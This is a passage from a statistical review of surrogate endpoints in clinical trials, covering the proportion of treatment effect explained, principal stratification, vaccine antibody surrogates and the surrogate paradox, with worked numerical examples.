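For cholesterol, PE is 1 − 0.131/0.261, or about 0.50, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.07 to 5.91. The interval is wide because PE is a ratio and the trial estimated its denominator imprecisely. That denominator, the unadjusted effect, could plausibly be anywhere between −0.50 and −0.02. Adjustment changed the estimate by 0.13, which is about a quarter of 0.50 but roughly six times 0.02. The change was statistically significant (P = 0.024), so the trial shows that cholesterol explains some of the effect.

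Freedman and colleagues found this encouraging for drugs that work like cholestyramine, and gave reasons why PE might fall short of 1 even if the drug worked only by lowering cholesterol. Total cholesterol may stand in for a particular type that does the damage, and a measurement at one year can't represent seven years of treatment. A man's cholesterol also varies from one test to the next, so adjusting for a single test doesn't fully adjust for his usual level. If S and T are linearly related and half the variation in S within each group is this kind of random noise, a surrogate that carries the entire treatment effect will have a PE of only 0.5.

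### How large the treatment effect must be

Freedman and colleagues calculated how often a trial could show that a perfect surrogate explains most of the effect. This frequency depends mainly on how large the unadjusted effect is relative to its standard error. The figures below assume that the adjusted and unadjusted estimates are about as closely correlated as they were in the cholestyramine trial.

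| Unadjusted effect, in standard errors | Chance of showing that PE is above 0.5 | Chance of showing that PE is above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 9% |
| 4 | 92% | 25% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 48% |
| 8 | almost 100% | 73% |

They concluded that a reasonably precise PE requires an unadjusted effect of at least four standard errors. The effect in the cholestyramine trial was 2.1 standard errors. Because standard errors shrink only with the square root of the number of patients, the trial would have needed about 13,000 men instead of 3,806 to reach four.

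Buyse and Molenberghs point out that once a trial has shown so large an effect on T, investigators may no longer need the surrogate, except to test later drugs that affect S and T in the same way. Freedman and colleagues suggested using cohort studies instead, which follow people without assigning them a treatment and often find larger effects. But in a cohort study, confounding can distort the effect of the exposure as well as the relation between S and T.

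A strong effect on S can also make PE harder to estimate. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, a review of possible surrogates in the eye, lists this among the measure's faults. If a drug changes S in nearly everyone, few treated patients can be compared with untreated patients who have the same value of S. In the cholestyramine trial, only seven men on placebo had cholesterol below 180.

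### Relative effect and adjusted association

Buyse and Molenberghs calculated the proportion explained (PE) for the macular degeneration trial, in which early sight loss was the surrogate for greater loss at one year. Interferon multiplied the odds of the later loss by 1.93, or by 1.44 after adjustment for the early loss. On the log scale, PE is 1 − 0.36/0.66, or 0.45, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.30 to 4.35. With 1,900 patients instead of 190 and the same proportions having each outcome, the interval would have been 0.22 to 0.75.

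They found 0.45 surprisingly low, given how closely the two endpoints were related, and proposed two other measures. The relative effect (RE) is the treatment effect on T divided by the treatment effect on S. Interferon multiplied the odds of early loss by 2.01, so RE is ln(1.93)/ln(2.01), or 0.94. Investigators could use RE to predict a later treatment's effect on T from its effect on S, which they can't do directly with PE.

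The adjusted association describes how strongly S predicts T among patients who received the same treatment. In this trial, patients with the early loss had 18.5 times the odds of the later loss (interval 8.9 to 38.8). The 190 patients were enough to show a strong association because each patient provides information about it. The interval for RE was much wider, from 0.20 to 3.15, because RE depends on two treatment effects that the trial had barely detected. With 1,900 patients, it would have been 0.73 to 1.20.

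Even a precise RE would come from only one comparison of treatments. Using it to predict the result of another trial assumes that the effect on T is proportional to the effect on S. Buyse and Molenberghs acknowledge that this may not be true, and checking it takes many trials.

### Why PE can be misleading

The connection between these measures is easiest to see when S and T are continuous and normally distributed. Let α be the treatment effect on S and β the treatment effect on T, so that RE = β/α. Let γ be the adjusted slope, the average difference in T between patients on the same treatment whose values of S differ by one unit.

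If the treatment changes S by α, the slope predicts a change in T of γα. The effect left after adjustment is the remainder, β − γα. Therefore

PE = 1 − (β − γα)/β = γα/β = γ/RE.

Buyse and Molenberghs object that PE mixes the slope γ, which describes differences between patients, with RE, which compares treatment effects, so the same PE can describe very different surrogates. Suppose S and T are measured in the same units. If S predicts every patient's T perfectly within each treatment group, with a slope of 1, but the treatment changes T twice as much as it changes S, PE is only 0.5. If S is a weak predictor with a slope of 0.2, and the treatment changes T one fifth as much as it changes S, PE is 1.

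The combination does have a rationale, though. PE equals 1 when the relation between S and T among patients correctly predicts the relation between the treatment effects, as the fourth criterion requires in this model. PE does not measure how accurately S predicts an individual's outcome or how large the effect on T is.

The proportion explained (PE) can also be above 1 or below 0. Suppose a drug prevents 30 deaths per 1,000 patients by lowering blood pressure but causes 10 through liver damage. It prevents 20 deaths overall, so the PE for blood pressure is 30/20, or 1.5. If the liver damage caused 40 deaths instead, the drug would cause 10 deaths overall, and the PE would be 30/(-10), or -3. A PE outside the range from 0 to 1 may therefore reflect a harmful side effect, but it may also be due to chance.

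Buyse and Molenberghs applied the formula to the number of letters patients could read, using the number at six months as S and at one year as T. The treatment effect was 2.83 letters on S and 4.12 on T, which gives an RE of 1.45. The slope was 0.95, so PE was 0.95/1.45, or 0.65. Neither treatment effect was statistically significant, and the intervals were -0.22 to 1.51 for PE and -0.48 to 3.39 for RE. The correlation between S and T within treatment groups was estimated much more precisely, at 0.75 with an interval from 0.69 to 0.82.

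### The choice of scale

PE also depends on how investigators measure the treatment effect. Freedman and colleagues give an example in which adjusting for the surrogate halves the log odds ratio from 2 to 1, so PE is 0.50. The odds ratio falls from 7.4 to 2.7. If investigators use the odds ratio and subtract 1, its value when there is no effect, PE is 0.73. The choice of measure matters less when effects are small, but Freedman and colleagues admit that it is often somewhat arbitrary.

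Odds ratios create another difficulty, because adjusting for a strong predictor of T can change an odds ratio even when the treatment has no effect on that predictor. Suppose the treatment doesn't affect the surrogate, and half the patients in each group have a good surrogate result and half a bad one. Among untreated patients, 10 per cent of those with a good result die and 80 per cent of those with a bad one. The treatment doubles the odds of death for both kinds of patient, raising these risks to 18 and 89 per cent. Overall, the risk rises from 45 to 54 per cent, which is an odds ratio of only 1.41. PE should be 0, since the treatment has no effect on S, but Freedman's formula gives about -1.

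Wang and Taylor (2002), in *A measure of the proportion of treatment effect explained*, criticised Freedman's PE for being highly variable and for relying on two models of the same data that may not both fit. Their alternative starts with the control group and asks what its risk would be if its surrogate values had the same distribution as the treated group's. PE is the resulting change in risk divided by the whole treatment effect. For a surrogate with two values,

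PE = (effect on S) × (difference in control-group risk between S = 1 and S = 0) / (effect on T).

In the macular degeneration trial, interferon increased early sight loss by 17 percentage points. In the placebo group, the risk of later loss was 65 percentage points higher in patients with early loss than in those without it. Multiplying these figures gives an expected increase in later loss of about 11 points. The actual increase was 16 points, so PE is 0.69, compared with 0.45 by Freedman's method on the same 190 patients. Using the risks in the interferon group instead gives a PE of 0.62.

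Taylor, Wang and Thiébaut (2005), in *Counterfactual Links to the Proportion of Treatment Effect Explained*, list conditions that keep this version between 0 and 1. The treatment must not worsen S, a better S must not go with a worse T in either group, and the treatment must not worsen T among patients with the same S. They consider the last condition plausible but less certain to hold than the others. The drug that damages the liver would violate it.

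### Berger's objection

Even a PE of exactly 1 would not be enough to infer an effect on T from an effect on S. Berger (2004) showed in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* that meeting the fourth criterion alone doesn't justify this inference.

Prentice had added further conditions to close this gap, so Berger's objection applies mainly to people who check only the fourth criterion. Reporting a high PE doesn't answer the objection. In the near-cancellation described earlier, the treatment changes S greatly but prevents only three events among 500 patients. PE on the risk scale is still exactly 1, because S accounts for all of that small benefit.

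### Giving PE a causal meaning

The phrase "proportion explained" suggests that the treatment produces part of its benefit by changing S. Adjusting for S can't establish this on its own, because S is measured after randomisation. A man on cholestyramine whose cholesterol is still 300 may have started with a much higher level or skipped his doses. He may differ in many ways from a man whose cholesterol is 300 on placebo, and randomisation doesn't make the two comparable.

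Taylor and colleagues used an imaginary HIV trial to examine when their version of PE would equal a causal proportion. In the trial, S was a rise in CD4 count by 16 weeks and T was survival to two years. One causal proportion, the proportion indirect, is the share of patients saved by the treatment who survived because it raised their CD4 count. Another, the proportion associative, also includes patients whose count rose because of the treatment but whom the treatment would have saved without that rise. No trial can count these patients directly, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without treatment.

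PE equals the proportion indirect if a patient's outcome depends on the surrogate value reached and not on how the patient reached it, an assumption that trial data can't confirm. For example, patients whose CD4 count rose because of a separate immune-stimulating drug would need to have the same chance of survival as patients on the same HIV treatment whose count rose without that drug.

To see how far the measures could diverge, Taylor and colleagues generated a million imaginary populations and kept the 537,028 in which PE was between 0 and 1. The correlation between PE and the proportion indirect was only 0.23. It fell to 0.09 when they kept only populations with features that a real trial could check, such as a moderate treatment effect and a similar relation between S and T in both groups. Also requiring the untestable condition to hold, even approximately, raised the correlation to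 0.44, and PE was within 0.2 of the proportion indirect in 69 per cent of the populations.

These figures show that a trial's results can look entirely ordinary even when PE is far from the causal proportion. They don't measure how often PE is misleading in practice, because Taylor and colleagues sampled the populations evenly and many of those populations would be biologically implausible.

Later work has made PE less dependent on particular statistical models. Wang, Parast and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free approach to quantifying the proportion of treatment effect explained*, developed an approach intended to avoid bias from a wrong model. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Jointly Longitudinal Outcomes and Surrogate Markers* (2026) extends PE to outcomes measured repeatedly, giving more weight to times when the treatment effect is larger. These methods still need causal assumptions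 for PE to describe how a treatment works. When some patients die before S is measured, the causal interpretation may also apply to fewer people. The causal interpretation of the measure proposed by Zhuang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *A Surrogate Measure for Time-Varying Biomarkers in Randomized Clinical Trials*, applies only to patients who would live long enough to have S measured under either treatment.

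*Doubly-robust evaluation of high-dimensional surrogate markers* (2020) argues that a variable can be a good surrogate if it captures the treatment effect on T, even if the treatment doesn't work through it. For instance, fever might be a good surrogate for recovery in an antibiotic trial, because the drug clears the infection and the fever falls as a result. PE could be high even though lowering the fever doesn't cure the infection. But that PE would apply only to the antibiotic, since paracetamol lowers a fever without clearing the infection.

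Better estimation also can't remove the problem of dividing by a small treatment effect. *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* notes that PE is undefined when the treatment has no effect on T. *A Bayesian Critique of Rank-Based Methods for Surrogate Marker Evaluation* (2026) still lists PE among the main approaches to evaluating surrogates, and adds that the US Food and Drug Administration has no formal statistical definition of a valid surrogate.

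## Causal definitions of a surrogate

Checking Prentice's fourth criterion involves comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same surrogate value. This can undo the balance that random assignment created, because a patient who reaches a good value without treatment may have been healthier from the start than one who needed the drug to reach it.

### How the comparison goes wrong

Suppose half the patients in a trial are robust (U = 1) and half are frail (U = 0), and nobody has measured which is which. A patient has a good surrogate result (S = 1) if treated or robust, so only untreated frail patients have a bad one (S = 0). The probability of survival is

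0.2 + 0.3S + 0.4U.

Z doesn't appear in this formula, so the treatment affects survival only by changing S.

| Patients | S without treatment | S with treatment | Survival without treatment | Survival with treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 0 | 1 | 20% | 50% |
| Robust | 1 | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| All | half have S = 1 | all have S = 1 | 55% | 70% |

The treatment raises survival from 55 to 70 per cent, and the whole gain comes through S. Among patients with S = 1, however, 70 per cent of the treated survive, compared with 90 per cent of the untreated, because all treated patients have S = 1 but only the robust untreated patients do. The surrogate therefore fails the fourth criterion even though the entire treatment effect passes through it, and a larger trial would only make the failure clearer. The proportion explained is also wrong. Wang and Taylor's version is 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.15, or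 2.33, when the true indirect share of the treatment effect is 1.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to construct. In this example, the frail patients are as before, but robust patients have a 70 per cent chance of survival without treatment, and the treatment raises it to 90 per cent by a route that bypasses S. Among patients with S = 1, 70 per cent now survive in both groups, so the surrogate passes the fourth criterion at the only value where the groups can be compared. Yet the treatment raises overall survival by 25 percentage points, and 10 of those points come from patients whose surrogate it did not change.

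Because of this problem, Frangakis and Rubin (2002) argued in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* that standard adjustments for a variable measured after treatment don't estimate causal effects. They called a variable that meets the fourth criterion a "statistical surrogate", to distinguish it from the causal kind they proposed. Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) allow one exception, when S is as good as randomised among patients with the same treatment and baseline characteristics. In the first example, investigators who measured robustness beforehand would see that robust patients do equally well in both groups. But they couldn't determine from the trial's data whether they had measured everything that matters.

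### Potential outcomes and principal strata

Frangakis and Rubin's alternative uses potential outcomes, the results that a patient would have under each treatment. Let S(1) be a patient's surrogate value if treated and S(0) the value if untreated, and let T(1) and T(0) be the corresponding values of the true endpoint. A trial can measure only S(1) and T(1) for a treated patient, and only S(0) and T(0) for an untreated one.

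A principal stratum is a group of patients who share the same pair of values, S(0) and S(1). When S has two values, there are four strata: patients whose result would be good with or without the treatment, those whose result would be bad either way, those whom the treatment would move from bad to good, and those whom it would move from good to bad. In the example, robust patients would have a good result either way, and the treatment would move frail patients from bad to good.

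Treatment can't move anyone between strata, because each stratum is defined by what would happen under both treatments. As *Hard, harder, hardest* explains, strata therefore act like characteristics recorded before the trial, and treatment is still randomised within each one. If investigators knew every patient's stratum, they could estimate a causal effect in each stratum by comparing its two treatment groups.

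Under Frangakis and Rubin's definition, S is a principal surrogate if the treatment has no average effect on T among patients whose S it would not change:

P(T(1) = 1 | S(1) = S(0) = s) = P(T(0) = 1 | S(1) = S(0) = s), for every value s.

In the first example, the robust patients have a 90 per cent chance of survival with or without treatment, so S is a principal surrogate even though it fails the fourth criterion. In the altered example, S meets that criterion but is not a principal surrogate, because the treatment helps robust patients without changing their S.

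This condition alone would allow some useless surrogates. The drug that turns urine orange changes S in everyone, so there are no patients with an unchanged S who could violate the condition. Gilbert and Hudgens, in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, call Frangakis and Rubin's condition average causal necessity and add a second, average causal sufficiency. This second condition, which urine colour fails, requires some constant C such that the treatment affects T in every group of patients whose S it changes by more than C.

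A principal surrogate that meets both conditions can still fail Prentice's definition. Suppose a treatment improves S in half the patients and worsens it in the other half, so that 50 per cent have a good result on S with or without treatment. If survival rises by 30 percentage points in the first half and falls by 10 in the second, the treatment raises overall survival by 10 points, but a trial that measured only S would find no difference between the groups.

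### Antibody levels as surrogates for vaccine protection

Gilbert and Hudgens had HIV vaccines in mind. Researchers running a vaccine trial must wait for enough participants to become infected, but they can measure antibodies with a blood test within weeks. If the antibody level reliably predicted protection, developers could use it to choose between vaccine designs, and regulators could use it in their decisions. Gilbert, Peng and colleagues (2025), several of them at the US Food and Drug Administration, later used vaccine development to illustrate a causal roadmap for provisional approval based on a surrogate.

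People who receive a placebo have almost no HIV-specific antibodies, because their immune systems have not been exposed to the proteins in the vaccine. In the first efficacy trial of an HIV vaccine, 44 of the 47 placebo recipients measured had antibody levels too low for the test to quantify. This makes the fourth criterion very hard to check, since there are no placebo recipients with high antibody levels to compare with vaccinated people. But it also makes principal strata simpler, because S(0) is the same for practically everyone. A person's stratum therefore depends only on S(1), the antibody level the person would have if vaccinated.

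Vaccine efficacy is the share of infections that a vaccine prevents, or 1 minus the ratio of the risk with the vaccine to the risk without it. Gilbert and Hudgens wanted to know how efficacy varies with S(1), the antibody level a person would have if vaccinated. More generally, they define a causal effect predictiveness (CEP) surface, which gives the treatment effect on T for each pair of values S(1) and S(0). Antibody level is a good surrogate if the vaccine does little for people who would make no antibodies and its efficacy rises with the amount people would make. If efficacy is the same at every level, antibody level doesn't predict who is protected.

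A lower infection rate among vaccinated people with more antibodies doesn't by itself show that antibodies are a good surrogate. Suppose half the participants would respond strongly to the vaccine and half weakly. In the vaccinated group, 2 per cent of strong responders and 8 per cent of weak responders become infected. In the placebo group, 10 per cent become infected, but nobody knows which of them would have responded strongly. Two quite different situations fit these results.

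| | Strong responders | Weak responders | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected if vaccinated | 2% | 8% | 5% |
| Situation A: infected on placebo | 4% | 16% | 10% |
| Situation A: efficacy | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Situation B: infected on placebo | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Situation B: efficacy | 80% | 20% | 50% |

In situation A, strong responders would have had fewer infections even without the vaccine, perhaps because their immune systems are healthier. The vaccine halves everyone's risk, so antibody level has no value as a surrogate. In situation B, the vaccine protects strong responders far better than weak ones.

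To tell these situations apart, investigators have to estimate how strongly each placebo recipient would have responded to the vaccine. Gilbert and Hudgens followed a proposal by the statistician Dean Follmann to measure a predictor of this response in both groups at the start of the trial. One candidate is the antibody response to a rabies vaccine. Responses to different vaccines can be closely related. Among 75 people who received hepatitis A and hepatitis B vaccines at the same time, the two antibody levels had a correlation of 0.85. Investigators can learn from the vaccinated group how well the rabies response predicts S(1), and they can apply the same relation to the placebo group because participants were randomised.

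Suppose half the participants respond well to the rabies vaccine. Of these, 80 per cent would respond strongly to the HIV vaccine, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. In situation A, 6.4 per cent of placebo recipients with a good rabies response become infected, against 13.6 per cent of the others. In situation B, 10 per cent of each group become infected, so researchers can now use infections in the placebo group to tell the two situations apart.

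The method assumes that the rabies response is unrelated to the risk of HIV infection once S(1) is taken into account. Gilbert and Hudgens consider this plausible because people don't catch rabies through sex. They can test the assumption in the vaccinated group but not in the placebo group. If people who respond well to the rabies vaccine also had less exposure to HIV, situation B could look like situation A. The method also assumes that the vaccine doesn't affect who becomes infected before the antibody measurement, and that vaccinating one participant doesn't change another's risk. This last assumption is doubtful for an infectious disease, but should be nearly true when the trial includes only a small part of the population at risk.

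Gilbert and Hudgens tested the method on simulated trials with 3,598 vaccinated participants and 1,805 on placebo, the same numbers as in the real HIV trial. They assumed that the vaccine prevented half of all infections. In one version, efficacy was 50 per cent at every antibody level. In the other, it was 20 per cent in the lowest quarter of antibody levels and rose to 40, 60 and 80 per cent in the next three. A test for a trend detected this rise in 88 per cent of simulated trials when the baseline measurement had a correlation of 0.5 with the antibody response, and in 99 per cent when the correlation was 0.7.

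Estimating efficacy at a particular level was harder. With the weaker predictor, only 64 per cent of the simulated trials detected any protection in the top quarter, where the vaccine prevented four in five infections. All the simulations satisfied the method's assumptions, so they don't show how it performs when an assumption is false.

The rising pattern also shows why Gilbert and Hudgens preferred a curve to a pass-or-fail test. Even the weakest responders had some protection, which suggests that the vaccine also works in ways that this antibody measurement doesn't capture. Strictly, that counts against causal necessity, but knowing the antibody level still makes predictions of protection much better.

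### Whether the surrogate carries the effect

Principal strata describe which patients benefit, but not how the benefit comes about. Suppose a vaccine produces antibodies and T cells (another part of the immune response) in exactly the same people, and only the T cells prevent infection. The vaccine protects the people whose antibodies it raises and nobody else. Antibody level is therefore a principal surrogate, even though the antibodies don't help prevent infection.

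Definitions based on mediation exclude such cases. They concern what would happen if someone could set the surrogate S directly, without changing the treatment. Let T(z, s) be a patient's outcome under treatment z with the surrogate set to s. The treatment has a direct effect if T(1, s) differs from T(0, s), since S is the same in both. The indirect effect is the part of the treatment's effect that comes from the change in S.

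Taylor and colleagues took their "proportion indirect" from a mediation framework that James Robins and Sander Greenland published in 1992, and their "proportion associative" from principal strata. The two measures differ in how they treat patients whose CD4 count rose on the drug but whom the drug would have saved even without that rise. Robins and Greenland count these patients as saved directly, whereas Frangakis and Rubin put them in the same principal stratum as patients who survived because of the rise.

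Investigators could estimate direct and indirect effects if they could randomise the surrogate as well as the treatment. In a vaccine trial, for example, they might infuse antibodies into randomly chosen participants. Few trials allow this, so the estimates usually depend on assumptions about confounding between S and T.

The statistician Steffen Lauritzen proposed a stricter definition, the strong surrogate, in 2004. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a surrogate through which the entire treatment effect passes, so that T(1, s) = T(0, s) for every s. An unmeasured factor such as robustness may still influence both S and T, so the surrogate in the first example is strong even though it fails the fourth criterion.

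Every strong surrogate is also a principal surrogate in Frangakis and Rubin's original sense. If treatment affects a patient's outcome only through S, and wouldn't change that patient's S, it can't change the outcome. But a principal surrogate need not be a strong one, as the vaccine that works through T cells shows.

Even with a strong surrogate, the treatment effect on T can be hard to predict. Yin and colleagues note that multiplying the treatment effect on S by the effect of S on T works when S and T are binary and unconfounded. It also happens to work in the first example, where 0.5 × 0.3 gives the correct 0.15, because improving S adds 30 percentage points to everyone's chance of survival. When some patients gain more than others from the same change in S, the product can be wrong, and in the surrogate paradox even its sign is wrong.

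Marshall Joffe and Tom Greene divided methods for evaluating surrogates into two families in 2009. *Surrogacy Validation for Time-to-Event Outcomes with Illness-Death Frailty Models* (Roberts, Elliott and Taylor, 2022) uses the same division. Causal-effects methods, such as mediation analysis, try to separate the part of the treatment effect on the true outcome T that passes through the surrogate S from the part that doesn't. The proportion explained has the same aim. Causal-association methods examine whether the treatment effect on S predicts the treatment effect on T, whether or not the effect on T passes through S. These include principal stratification and comparisons of treatment effects across many trials.

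Prediction is the more direct goal for someone deciding whether to approve a drug. But antibodies in the T-cell example have the same weakness as fever in an antibiotic trial. They would be useless as a surrogate in a trial of a new vaccine that raised antibodies without producing T cells.

### Can strata that nobody observes be useful?

Dawid and Didelez (2012), in *Imagine a Can Opener*, compare principal stratification to the joke about a castaway who has only tinned food and solves the problem by assuming a can opener. They doubt that an analysis based on strata can reveal anything about the real world, because nobody can observe which stratum a patient belongs to.

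Besides the missing data, Dawid and Didelez object to the assumption behind strata that each patient has one fixed response to each treatment. If a man's cholesterol might or might not fall on a drug, depending on events that are unpredictable even in principle, there may be no fact about which stratum he belongs to. They accept strata only where some real characteristic, measurable before treatment, determines the response. Robustness could be such a characteristic in the first example, but if doctors could measure it, they could adjust for it directly and would have much less need for strata.

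The practical side of this objection is easier to answer in vaccine trials than in most others. Investigators can measure S(1) in vaccinated participants, and S(0) hardly varies, so they have to predict S(1) only for the placebo group. If the surrogate is blood pressure, which varies with or without treatment, one of the two values is missing for every patient. No trial can show how the two values are related in the same person, so any estimate depends on an assumption about that relationship.

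In some diseases the strata are hard even to define. Roberts and colleagues studied a prostate cancer trial in which S was the time until the cancer spread to distant parts of the body and T was the time until death from any cause. Some men died before any spread, so they had no value of S to compare. Instead, Roberts and colleagues based their method on each man's underlying rates of spread and death, which requires further assumptions about how those rates would be related under the two treatments.

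### Pearl's objection and the vaccine researchers' reply

The computer scientist Judea Pearl thought principal surrogacy addressed the wrong problem. In *Principal Stratification* (2011), he argues that any definition of a surrogate must cover what happens when conditions change, because later studies will measure S without T. If nothing changed between studies, he says, an ordinary correlation between S and T would be enough.

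Pearl reports that he and Elias Bareinboim had found examples of variables that pass the test for principal surrogacy but are useless for prediction under new conditions, and of others that predict perfectly but fail the test.

The vaccine that works through T cells illustrates the former. A hypothetical blood test illustrates the latter. The test tracks the true cause of a disease but, for reasons unrelated to the disease, never registers a change in one patient in ten. Those patients benefit from treatment with no change in S, which violates causal necessity. Yet the average change in S is always nine tenths of the average change in the cause. If a given change in the cause always has the same effect on T, the test will predict the average benefit of any drug that works through that cause.

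Pearl also rejects Frangakis and Rubin's reason for leaving mediation out, which was that outcomes under a directly chosen value of S are incompatible with studies that don't control S. He replies that how a treatment works doesn't depend on whether anyone has the technology to manipulate each step. He adds that studying direct effects only in people whose intermediate variable didn't change can give odd results. For example, a researcher could define the direct effect of a grandfather's income on a child's education only in families where that income made no difference to the father's education.

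Gilbert, Hudgens and Wolfson (2011), in *Commentary on “Principal Stratification — a Goal or a Tool?” by Judea Pearl*, concede that the CEP surface is not of ultimate scientific interest. But they defend other uses of principal strata, such as studying how a vaccine affects people who become infected despite it. Comparing infected people in the vaccine and placebo groups would be misleading if the vaccine had prevented infection in those with the strongest immune systems. Investigators would instead want to compare people who would become infected either way, who form a principal stratum. Pearl accepts a similar use, for the effect of a treatment on patients who would survive with or without it.

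The two sides agree more about surrogates than their argument suggests. According to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, principal stratification also requires statistical generalisability: the surrogate must accurately predict the true endpoint outside the original data. Gilbert and Hudgens likewise limited their method to settings the same as or similar to the trial's. They wrote that applying an antibody result to a different population or a reformulated vaccine would require experiments that deliberately change the antibody level, studies of how the vaccine works, and combined evidence from several trials.

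## The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate that is good for patients and still leave the patients worse off. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. In their definition, the treatment has a positive average effect on the surrogate S, and S has a positive average effect on the true outcome T, but the treatment has a negative average effect on T. "Positive" means better, so S might be a good test result and T survival. A drug that improves S but has no effect on T is not an example, because the paradox requires harm.

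Chen and colleagues define the effect of S on T causally, as the change in T that would follow if someone could set S directly. Other work, such as *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026), requires only that S and T be positively associated. Investigators can observe an association, but it may differ from the causal effect and can even have the opposite sign.

### Surrogates that meet the earlier definitions

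Chen and colleagues showed that the paradox can occur with a statistical surrogate (one that meets Prentice's fourth criterion), a principal surrogate or a strong surrogate. A hypothetical trial with 100 patients per group illustrates all three cases. The surrogate, S, has three levels, and a patient's chance of survival depends only on the level reached.

| Level of S | Survival at that level | Control patients | Treated patients | Control survivors | Treated survivors |
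|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10 | 30 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 70% | 80 | 20 | 56 | 14 |
| 2 | 80% | 10 | 50 | 8 | 40 |
| All | | 100 | 100 | 66 | 60 |

The treatment moves 40 patients from level 1 up to level 2 and 20 patients from level 1 down to level 0. The average of S rises from 1.0 to 1.2, and a higher level always means better survival. But the chance of survival rises by 10 percentage points for each of the 40 patients and falls by 50 points for each of the 20, so six more patients die.

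Treated and control patients with the same level of S have the same survival, so Prentice's fourth criterion holds. The treatment does not affect survival in patients whose S it does not change, so S is a principal surrogate in Frangakis and Rubin's original sense. The treatment's whole effect on survival passes through S, so S is also a strong surrogate.

The fourth criterion gives more protection when S has only two values. By the earlier product formula, a treatment that improves S must then improve T if patients with good results on S do better on T. This rules out the paradox based on association, but not the causal one.

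Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, give an example with continuous measurements that shows the difference. Leaving out random noise, it is

S = Z + W and T = S − 2Z − 4W,

where W is a hidden factor that raises S and lowers T. S could be a protective hormone that the body produces in larger amounts when the disease is severe. The treatment raises everyone's S by 1, which raises T by 1, but it also lowers T by 2 directly. The net effect is a loss of 1.

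The fourth criterion still holds exactly. Among patients with the same S, the treated ones have less severe disease, because the drug accounts for part of their hormone level. With the noise levels Ma and colleagues chose, their W averages half a unit lower, which adds 2 to T and cancels the drug's direct harm. Patients with more of the hormone do worse, because they are sicker. An investigator with data on both endpoints would therefore treat a rise in S as a bad sign and correctly predict that the drug does harm. A biologist who knew only that the hormone protects patients would wrongly predict a benefit.

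### How the paradox arises

In *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (2013), the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proved that the association-based version of the paradox can occur only if at least one of three conditions holds: the treatment harms patients by a path that bypasses the surrogate S, something confounds the relation between S and the true outcome T, or the treatment fails to improve S in the same patients in whom S improves T.

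The paradox is easiest to picture when a drug has a harmful side effect. Suppose a drug raises the chance of a good surrogate result by 40 percentage points, and a good result adds 20 points to the chance of survival. The drug then adds 0.4 × 0.2, or 8 points, through S. If its toxicity takes away 12 points, survival falls by 4 points. Any toxicity that takes away more than 8 points makes the drug harmful overall, so a large effect on S can conceal the harm from a fairly modest side effect. Encainide and flecainide probably harmed patients in this way, by provoking fatal heart rhythms. Torcetrapib, which improved cholesterol levels but raised the death rate, may also have harmed patients through a side effect.

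In the earlier example of robust and frail patients, an unmeasured trait made a good surrogate fail the fourth criterion. Such confounding can also make a harmful change in a surrogate look beneficial. Suppose half the patients are robust and have a 90 per cent chance of survival, and the other half are frail and have a 50 per cent chance. A good result on S lowers either figure by 5 points, perhaps because it strains the body. Without treatment, 80 per cent of robust patients and 20 per cent of frail ones have a good result. Patients with good results then have 77 per cent survival, compared with 58 per cent for the others. But a drug that gives everyone a good result lowers overall survival from 67.5 to 65 per cent. Chen and colleagues' definition excludes this case, because S itself does harm.

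The paradox can also occur when a treatment has no side effects and S is beneficial on average, if patients differ enough.

| | 60% of patients | 40% of patients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good S without treatment | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of a good S with treatment | 90% | 10% | 58% |
| Effect of a good S on survival | −10 points | +50 points | +14 points |
| Effect of treatment on survival | −6 points | −10 points | −7.6 points |

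The treatment improves S in the majority, which slightly lowers their survival, and worsens S in the minority, whose survival depends heavily on it. The treatment therefore harms both groups, but an investigator who knew only the averages would multiply 0.28 by 0.14 and predict that survival would rise by about 4 percentage points.

For a strong surrogate with two values, the exact relation is

effect on T = (average effect on S) × (average effect of S on T) + covariance.

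The covariance, which no trial can measure directly, describes how the two effects vary together from patient to patient. It is positive if the treatment improves S most in the patients who benefit most from a better S, and negative if the treatment improves S most in those who benefit least. In the table it is −11.5, which more than cancels the expected gain of 4 points.

Yin and colleagues describe a similar example, which Chen and colleagues built around antiarrhythmic drugs. In 70 per cent of patients, the drug raises the chance of suppressing the arrhythmia from 2 to 99 per cent, but suppression adds only one percentage point to survival. In the other 30 per cent, survival depends almost entirely on suppression, and the drug lowers the chance of suppression from 98 to 79 per cent. On average, the drug increases suppression by 62 points and suppression increases survival by 30 points,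 yet the drug lowers survival by 5 points. These invented, extreme figures illustrate what is possible, and CAST offers no evidence that its patients divided this way.

In the antiarrhythmic example, the sign reverses because the hidden trait, besides being a confounder, changes how much the drug affects S and how much S affects survival. Confounding alone need not change the sign, as the earlier example of robust and frail patients showed, although Yin and colleagues attribute the reversal to the unmeasured confounder.

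### Fleming and DeMets's diagrams

Many doctors know these problems from diagrams in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials: Are We Being Misled?*, a 1996 paper by the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets. The diagrams show the disease, the surrogate and the true endpoint as points joined by arrows, and illustrate four ways a surrogate can fail.

In one diagram, the disease causes both S and T, but S has no influence on T. The association between S and T is then due to confounding, and a drug that changes only S does not help the patient. In another, the disease affects T through several pathways and the treatment blocks only the one that runs through S, so the disease continues to do damage through the others. In a third, the treatment works through a pathway that does not affect S, so a trial that measures only S would miss a real benefit. In the last, the treatment also affects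 T through mechanisms unrelated to the disease, such as toxicity.

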